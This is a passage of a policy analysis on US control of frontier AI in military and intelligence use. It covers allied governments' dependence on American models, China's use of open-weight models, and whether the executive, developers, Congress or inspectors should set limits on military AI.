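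The other episode concerns a method for generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had created the flawed method and pushed it into a NIST standard, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026). The cryptographer Bruce Schneier said the flaw could only be described as a back door. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products, though RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014.

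Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, tried to stop this from happening again. In 2015 the House voted 383 to 43 for his amendment barring NIST from spending money on consulting the NSA or CIA to alter cryptographic standards, but Congress dropped it from the final bill. Massie said on 5 December 2026 that AI would inevitably discover the secret back doors, if it hadn't already. If he is right that more exist, the NSA has a reason to want a pause that is unrelated to China. He offered no evidence of another, and the companies say the weaknesses they found have always been in the mathematics, which is different from a planted flaw.

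The NSA's conduct in this case is mostly reassuring. An agency that wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have little reason to tell the world to replace the affected methods, and VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected. There is also more reason to trust the new standards than Dual_EC, because NIST chose them through a public competition in which researchers around the world attacked the candidates. But at least two companies knew about the weaknesses, so the NSA could not have kept them secret for long anyway. The harder test would be a weakness that one company found and reported only to the NSA, because nobody outside would know how the agency had handled it.

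In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, and have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would test. However, the Pentagon funds them, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from OpenAI than from the NSA.

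## How other governments depend on American models, or avoid them

Allied governments use many of the same models as the Pentagon but have much less power over the companies that make them. An ally depends on both the developer, which decides who gets a model and on what terms, and the US government, which can overrule the developer. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic and sign up its rivals, but in 2026 the British and South Korean governments could do little more than ask for access, and they couldn't always tell whether the developer or the US government had refused.

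### Who lost access in June

South Korea had only just got access when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with the Commerce Department's order. On 2 June Anthropic had added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The science ministry joined through the Korea Internet & Security Agency, and the new members reportedly included Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. After the order, an official said only that the ministry was "currently verifying the facts" and discussing its response with the Office of National Security, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026).

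SK Telecom seems to have lost its access even earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company soon after the expansion, and Anthropic complied at once, although no official had yet threatened export controls. The carrier employs seven people in China, but affiliates of its parent, SK Group, have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. The concern about the parent may have been reasonable, but the request was informal, so, as with other such requests, there was no order to challenge.

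Fable 5 came back on 1 July after a shutdown of about 18 days. Older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 kept working throughout, according to the Estonian technology site AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. The model had been out for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily.

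Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer than American ones. The government's partial release on 26 June covered only American organisations (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when its foreign partners could regain access. Nobody has published when the Korean members got the model back. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, called Washington's approach volatile and warned that it undercuts global safety.

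The shutdown strengthened calls in Korea for a domestic alternative, which the government already had a programme to develop. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told The Korea Times that replacing the leading global models with domestic ones would be extremely difficult. He wanted Korea to use its strength in chip manufacturing to secure access instead. This is realistic because American developers also depend on Korea's Samsung and SK hynix, which make much of the memory in the world's AI chips.

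### Britain's access through a testing body

The UK started in an unusually good position. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, and AISI published its evaluation within a week. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the institute as the only non-American body that could judge the model's safety. Britain's intelligence services also had access to Mythos through AISI, according to an Axios report summarised in The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Like the NSA's red teams, they relied on access that Anthropic had arranged for another purpose.

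After the June order, Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. An anonymous source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption, and Britain did not get one before the controls ended for everyone. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the ban mattered for defence because drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security now use the most capable models. The order did not name Mythos Preview, and it is unclear whether the intelligence services lost access to it too.

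In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), although comparable American organisations did get it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was reportedly the first time AISI had not received a major model before launch. Anthropic did not explain the decision. British officials feared that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration, though OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the September decision now looks like an exception.

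Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. Developers who want good testing therefore have a reason to keep sending models to AISI, but this does not oblige them to supply British intelligence agencies.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after more than three months of talks about the scope of its access, and may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Mythos 5.1 had been released by then, but ENISA did not have access to it. The European Commission plans to have its own secure platform for testing such models by the end of 2026.

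Britain also has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for domestic developers, which it set up before the June order. The fund is small by industry standards. The increase in Anthropic's spending on computing in the first nine months of 2026 was about 20 times as large. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, wanted Britain to be strong in "key parts of the value chain" that other countries cannot do without, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. This is a more modest goal than building a rival to Claude, and Lim gave Korea much the same advice.

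### What another cutoff would stop

Governments that worry about relying on American models can buy American systems with assurances, back a national developer or build on domestic open-weight models. The table gives estimates of what each buyer would keep and lose if the US government stopped American companies from supplying it.

| Buyer | What it would probably keep | What it would lose or struggle to replace |
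|---|---|---|
| NATO | Its data, and for a time the installed Maven software | Palantir's updates and support |
| British Ministry of Defence | Its data and the computers that hold it | Palantir's updates and support, and later the software itself |
| French armed forces | Mistral's models on French computers | New American servers and chips |
| Chinese military | Every model it has downloaded | Little, since the US already restricts sales of advanced chips to China |

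### NATO and the British Ministry of Defence

NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the alliance's technology agency, NCIA. NATO did not disclose the price, Breaking Defense reported in *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, during the Anthropic shutdown. It is also approved to run on NATO's classified network, and the alliance is extending it to subordinate headquarters, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

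Maven leaves NATO fairly well protected against losing a particular model, because the platform can use any AI model. NATO gives models from Meta and the French company Mistral as examples. If Washington again barred foreigners from an American model, staff could switch to Mistral's and keep using Maven, though they would face the same work on prompts and testing as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. NATO would still depend on Palantir, the American company that makes Maven, whichever model it used.

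NATO seems comfortable with that dependence. On 7 July it signed contracts with the American companies Anduril and Palantir and the French company Athea to develop a new air command system, and it will choose one of the three, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards*. NATO is also a member of Project Glasswing, so its access to Mythos depends on Anthropic and Washington, as Korea's did.

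Britain's dependence on Palantir is better documented. The Ministry of Defence signed a £240.6 million contract on 30 December 2025, running from April 2026 to March 2029, according to its *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026). The contract covers software that analyses data for decisions ranging from strategy to live operations. The official notices do not name any language model, so the contract is evidence of dependence on a platform rather than on a frontier model.

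The UK Ministry of Defence explained in its *Transparency Notice* (2025) why it did not hold a competition. It said that changing supplier would mean rebuilding the underlying data architecture, getting new security approvals and retraining staff. A change would also disrupt current military operations and make it harder to work with NATO allies who use Palantir. The Pentagon faced the same obstacles to replacing Claude.

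Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said that the ministry controls the system on which Palantir's software sits, that any change to the data arrangements needs the ministry's consent, and that "All data will remain sovereign", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK says military data remains sovereign under Palantir deal*. These protections are useful against a supplier that copies or withholds information, but they don't address an objection from a member of the House of Lords, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Ministry of Defence*. He argued that even if Britain owned every file, Palantir would hold the skill of using the data, embedded in its proprietary software. The ministry's own reason for avoiding a competition supports his argument.

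The ministry had not published its £240m Palantir contract by November, so outsiders can't check whether it guarantees support if Washington objects. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, reports that the ministry blamed an administrative error. In the decade to March 2026, the ministry published Palantir contracts worth $128 million but paid the company $375 million, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in Fakti.bg's *British government paid Palantir $247 million more than published contracts*. Part of the difference arose because at least one contract was secret for national security reasons.

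A paper from the University of Surrey advises mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments rather than through commercial contracts. This makes sense because Palantir or Anthropic can't promise that Washington will let them deliver. But such a guarantee would be hard to get from an administration that reportedly refused Britain an exemption of a few weeks.

### The French armed forces and Mistral

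France has gone furthest among the allies in backing its own developer. Its armed forces ministry and Mistral announced a cooperation agreement in March 2025. In December 2025 the ministry followed with a three-year framework agreement run by its defence AI agency, AMIAD, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. Under the agreement, the armed services can use Mistral's models, assistants and document tools. So can attached bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). France has not announced the agreement's value. A framework agreement sets terms for later orders, so the range of bodies covered doesn't show how many soldiers use the models.

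Mistral runs its models on France's own infrastructure and adapts them with defence data, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. By April 2026, Mistral and the ministry were also researching robotics and embedded systems (software that runs inside equipment), as Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, has a separate project, Pendragon, to create a combat unit of autonomous robots, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies.

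France therefore has to manage one outside party instead of two, and that party is subject to French law. But France still depends on foreign hardware. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces ordered its classified AI supercomputer, which it called the most powerful in Europe, from the French telecoms company Orange and the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The chips that do the AI work almost certainly come from Nvidia. This dependence would cause problems more slowly than the one Britain discovered in June. A US export ban would not shut down the supercomputer already installed in a Paris suburb, but France would have trouble expanding or replacing it.

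The gap in capability is more immediate, though no public test compares the French military's version of Mistral with ChatGPT or Claude on military work. The best evidence concerns cyber security. In AISI's tests in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. European governments and institutions then spent months asking for Mythos, which they probably would not have done if Mistral had offered an equivalent.

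Some European companies are trying to close the gap for particular military uses. According to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, Mistral has formed a defence alliance with Helsing, a German maker of military AI. A specialised model for drones may not need to match the best general model, so specialising may be a better use of limited money than competing with Mythos.

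### The Chinese military and open-weight models

China's military cannot buy from American developers, but its researchers have used models that those developers released publicly. In 2024, researchers including some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama 2 and adapted with about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company could not stop the researchers from using a model they had already downloaded.

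Chinese developers have since published strong open-weight models, and China's military has turned to them. Reuters reviewed research papers, patents and procurement records in October 2025 and found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, compared with one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself on combat-support missions at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a human team would need 48 hours.

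Tenders show what the Chinese military wants and papers show what researchers have tried, but both may be well ahead of what units use. The total size of the effort is also unknown. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the military in 2023 and 2024, but these cover every kind of AI, and probably most did not involve language models.

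The Chinese military has little reason to worry about a developer's usage policy. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence with almost no restrictions, and Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work. In EdgeRunner's refusal tests, R1 also answered more of the soldiers' questions than the American models listed. The military's access to chips is less secure. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that cited Nvidia's A100, which the US has barred from sale to China since 2022, and 15 that cited Huawei's alternative. The universities may have bought the Nvidia chips before the ban. Running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the export restrictions mainly affect the military through its suppliers, who need enough computing power to train each new model.

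In December 2025, AISI cited outside estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to eight months. Chinese models have already caught up on some tasks that alarmed Washington. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from the company Moonshot, matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests after the June order, though those tests were too easy to show that Kimi was close to Mythos. A lag of several months hardly matters for drafting reports or sorting documents. It matters more in cyber operations, where the side with the better model can find a flaw and exploit it, or repair its own systems, before the other side knows the flaw exists.

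## Who should decide the limits on military AI

Allied governments mostly have to accept the limits that Washington and American developers agree on. Within the US, the executive branch, the developers, Congress, or independent checkers such as testing centres and inspectors general could set those limits. Each has serious supporters, though few of them want one institution to decide everything.

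Two invented cases help to compare the possible decision-makers. In the first, the naval base project, a military counterintelligence office uses purchased phone data to rank a city's residents by how closely they resemble spies, probably without needing a warrant. In the second, a commander sends 50 drones over enemy territory for two hours to destroy rocket launchers. The enemy jams the radio link, so the drones choose their own targets. An onboard model mistakes a water company's truck, loaded with long pipes, for a launcher, and a drone kills the crew. In each case it matters who could have stopped the harm, who would find out about it, and who would have to answer for it.

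### The executive, limited only by existing law

The Pentagon wants officials who answer to an elected president to decide how the military uses AI, with no limits beyond the law. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended this view in August. He accepted that companies may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argued that a company can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who set the terms of war should be those most accountable to the public. He also agreed with Judge Lin that the government can't end judicial review just by invoking national security.

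This works fairly well for the drones. The commander could have called off the mission or chosen an area with less traffic. The Pentagon would probably hear about the deaths and could investigate, discipline officers and pay the families. But punishment gets harder as the machine decides more. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, and a commander who followed an approved procedure may have shown neither. The commander, the officials who approved the weapon and the programmers would each have contributed to the deaths, perhaps without any of them doing enough to deserve punishment.

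The rules that bind the commander are also vague and easy to change. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes one critic as saying, "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems." On 5 June Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Ten days later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking how the update would protect service members and arguing that it would increase the risk to civilians.

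The accountability argument is much weaker for the naval base project. Only the office's own lawyers and superiors could stop it. The residents would probably never find out, and voters can't punish a president for a programme they have never heard of. Secrecy can also block a lawsuit. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications.

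Defenders of executive control can answer that Congress already receives secret briefings and formal notices. Under recent defence acts, the Pentagon must brief Congress on any change to the directive and report each year until the end of 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the 2026 act also requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive and explain why in an unclassified notice. These requirements are useful, but they cover weapons rather than purchased data, and a waiver notice can arrive weeks after the decision.

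### The developer, through contract terms and training

Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks developers should have the final say. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The company claims the narrower right to refuse a sale without the government punishing it.

There is a case for giving developers more influence than that. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that developers have a responsibility for what their AI systems do. If they share the blame, they should have some say in how customers use their models.

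American courts rarely hold military suppliers liable for faulty designs. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier generally escapes liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. If drones killed a water crew because their AI model mistook pipes for rockets, the model's developer would probably owe the families nothing. But the same rule gives the developer a good reason to warn the Pentagon beforehand that the model makes this mistake.

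Unlike the other institutions, the developer can influence what the drones decide while they are out of contact, because it trains the model. It could train the model to reject a target when its confidence is low. That might save the water crew, but it might also spare a real launcher, which would then fire. This is why the Pentagon worries about weapons that fail to engage, and why it should set the acceptable error rates itself.

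The developer has much less power over the naval base project. Anthropic's ban would depend on someone inside objecting. If the project went ahead and a journalist exposed it years later, the company would face bad publicity, but its directors are unelected and could not be voted out.

A company's limits can also lose their effect as soon as a rival accepts the contract, as OpenAI did in February. A public refusal can still change the rival's terms. Public criticism pushed OpenAI to tighten its terms, but this depended on unusual public attention.

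If every leading developer insisted on the same limits, the government could not avoid them by switching suppliers. But a few companies would then actually hold the private veto that Thayer objects to. A developer's limits are therefore easiest to defend when the government can still buy from another company, which is also when those limits constrain it least.

### What the other suppliers learned

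Anthropic's supporters at the D.C. Circuit had little in common politically. Anthropic's April brief lists retired senior military officers, former service secretaries, former national security officials, the libertarian Cato Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a teachers' union. The retired officers and former secretaries supported its request to suspend the designation, so not everyone with a long military career saw the exclusion as protecting soldiers. But most of these groups could support Anthropic's case and still want Congress, rather than companies, to set the limits on military AI.

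Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union came closest to defending the limits themselves. But their argument about the data agencies collect is a complaint about the law, and a better statute would address it more fully than a contract term.

Trade associations were more worried about procurement. TechNet and three other associations argued in a brief that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a finding of supply chain risk, the safeguards Congress wrote protect nobody. They predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. They also argued that forcing a developer to change its model raises a free speech problem, because the model is an expressive product.

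A supplier that fears being excluded from government work may keep quiet about technical faults as well as political disagreements. Suppose an engineer finds that a model used in military drones often misidentifies vehicles carrying pipes. The company would report the fault if it trusted the Pentagon. But if it expected officials to treat the warning as reluctance to cooperate, it might wait and fix the fault in the next version, and the commander would send the drones without knowing about it.

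Thayer partly answers this by saying that companies remain free to criticise. But Foretek (2026) reported that in November his institute urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. If a developer's warnings about its own technology can help to justify excluding the company, developers are safer not giving such warnings.

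The evidence that others have gone silent is mixed. Employees of OpenAI and Google publicly supported Anthropic, but in their personal capacities. No rival frontier developer appears under its own name on the April list. Rivals stood to gain Anthropic's work, so commercial interest could explain their absence as well as fear could.

### Congress, by statute

A law limiting military AI would apply whichever company the Pentagon bought from, so the Pentagon could not avoid the limits by switching to a more willing developer. A law would also spare developers from negotiating public policy in private emails. Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, October 2026) calls for robust limits in the annual defence authorisation act.

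The Senate Armed Services Committee had already drafted some limits on military AI. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, test weapons against realistic enemies, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. The rules would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

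These rules would help after the drone strike. Investigators could look up the model's inputs and its recorded reason for choosing the truck, though a neural network's recorded reason may not be the real one. The rules might not have prevented the strike, because the enemy had jammed the link and nobody could intervene. The ability to keep operating when jammed is one of the main military reasons for letting drones choose targets. The committee would have to decide whether a drone that loses contact must stop attacking.

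The draft could do more about the naval base project. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US. Read literally, the ban would end the project, but it would also prevent the government from using the technology to pursue a single suspected agent, which even Anthropic would presumably allow. The Arms Control Association judged the draft's surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. Vague wording could let the office's lawyers argue that the office was studying foreign agents.

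Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, fits the project much better. It defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to map people's habits, movements or associations, and has a separate term for dossiers, watchlists and scores on identifiable people. The office's ranking would involve both. "Domestic person-based analysis" would count as a high-consequence use, which an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to approve in writing. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using that category of application and name the accountable decision-makers. The approving official could be Emil Michael, so the notice to Congress matters more than the written approval.

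Gillibrand also defines a "materiel target", such as a missile or a vehicle, separately from a person, and defines "local defense" of a place or ship. Those terms would let Congress treat an interceptor differently from a drone that hunts people, a distinction that Amodei and Michael never agreed on. Her bill covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets alone, while another bill in the U.S. Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because of the "or", the second bill could cover a weapon that only identifies targets and leaves a person to fire.

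| Measure | What it would do | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence authorisation act | Requires notice of waivers for autonomous weapons and assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems | Law |
| House bill for 2027 (H.R. 8800) | In the committee's version, gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and to set procedures for identifying the responsible commanders | Passed the House 216–212 on 22 July |
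| Senate bill for 2027 (S. 4784) | Writes human judgment, testing, record-keeping and limits on domestic tracking into law | Committee approved it 18–9; a vote to begin debate failed 50–46 on 14 July |
| Gillibrand's bill (S. 4656) | Requires senior approval and notice to Congress for high-consequence uses | Introduced on 2 June and referred to committee |
| Senator Mark Kelly's bill (S. 4682) | Sets requirements for human judgment in the use of force | Introduced on 4 June and referred to committee; large parts are in S. 4784 |

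The vote counts come from *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced their own proposals, but the Senate committee mostly followed a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, so legal limits have some support in both parties.

Congress has also had the chance to change the rules on excluding suppliers. Section 812 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has the same title as Section 3252, the Pentagon power that Lin found Hegseth had misused, so it probably amends that power. Other sections of the bill cover competition in AI procurement and adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform. A House committee voted down an amendment responding to the Anthropic dispute, according to the news aggregator Briefly's *House amendment responding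 to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

Changing Section 3252 alone would not help Anthropic, because the surviving designation rests on Section 4713. Congress could settle the judges' disagreement over that section by stating whether "manipulate" requires hostile intent. Congress can also exclude suppliers by statute. As Basumallik and colleagues note, the 2019 defence act effectively banned the government from using Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act bans DeepSeek. Legislation takes longer than a letter from Hegseth, but members have to vote for it in public.

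The obvious objection to leaving the limits to Congress is that it legislates slowly. A statute written around today's drones could be obsolete in two years, or could ban something the military urgently needs. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to revisit them. This is practical because Congress passes the defence act nearly every year. A ban on profiling whole cities should not need an expiry date, however, because better models make the practice more dangerous.

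### Independent testers and inspectors

Some of the work needs technical skill or secrecy that Congress cannot provide. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research centres assess frontier models, and this could extend to military uses. Testers could show the drones' model thousands of pictures of trucks, pipes and launchers, in dust and bad light, and measure how often it made the fatal mistake. Congress or the Pentagon would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable.

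The checks already in law are weaker. The 2026 act created a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the major systems by January 2028. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which signed the 2025 agreements with the developers, leads the team. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, according to Basumallik and colleagues. A tool that 30 analysts use to profile a city would not count.

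The Senate bill would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check whether autonomous weapons work under realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough money to do the testing.

Testing does not protect against the naval base project, because a more accurate tool would reveal more about innocent people. Only someone who can see what the analysts are doing and question whether they should be doing it could protect against it.

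An inspector general could fill that role. These officials investigate their own departments, can handle classified material and report to Congress. They could read logs like the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor recorded. According to Lawfare, the 2026 act requires each intelligence agency to track the lawfulness, safety and accountability of its AI systems, and an inspector general could compare those records with the logs.

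Inspectors depend on the people they investigate. The secretary of defense can legally block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed that inspector general along with more than a dozen others. Inspectors also usually investigate after the harm is done. They can still deter some harm, because officials who expect someone to read the log may not start the project.

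Congress should decide about the naval base project, because the question is how much privacy Americans keep, and an inspector should check that the office obeys. For the drones, Congress should set a general rule, people outside the programme should test them frequently, and the commander should remain responsible for sending them. In both cases, developers should be free to refuse and to report faults, but the protection should not depend on their doing so.

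### What becomes possible in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Adam Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee and Reed its Senate counterpart. Reed could then push his own text on autonomous weapons as chair.

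The outgoing Congress may act first. At the end of November the leaders of the two committees were still negotiating a final 2027 defence act, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If they don't finish before 3 January, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic chairs.

Reed could therefore settle for the present Senate language, with its loose surveillance protections, while Republicans still share responsibility for it. Or he could wait and write something closer to Gillibrand's bill, at the risk of leaving the military without statutory limits for most of another year. Settling now looks better for limiting weapons, since he could still strengthen the surveillance rules later. Whichever he chooses, the Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although support for it in the defence bill looks tenuous, according to Defense Daily's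 *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote*.

The new majorities still could not legislate alone. Senate Democrats would be four votes short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders are also resisting a special committee on AI because it would reduce their powers.

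Congress can investigate without the president's signature. According to Greenberg Traurig, Smith has promised more public testimony from senior officials, a revived investigations subcommittee and scrutiny of contracts awarded to private companies. His committee could demand the eight classified-network agreements that Senator Warren has asked to see, and compare the terms for OpenAI, Google and xAI with those the Pentagon refused Anthropic. It could also question Hegseth or his successor about the annual review of Anthropic's designation and the milder measures the Pentagon considered, if any. By 31 January, the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI must send Congress a policy for governing such systems, including guardrails to keep humans making the decisions.
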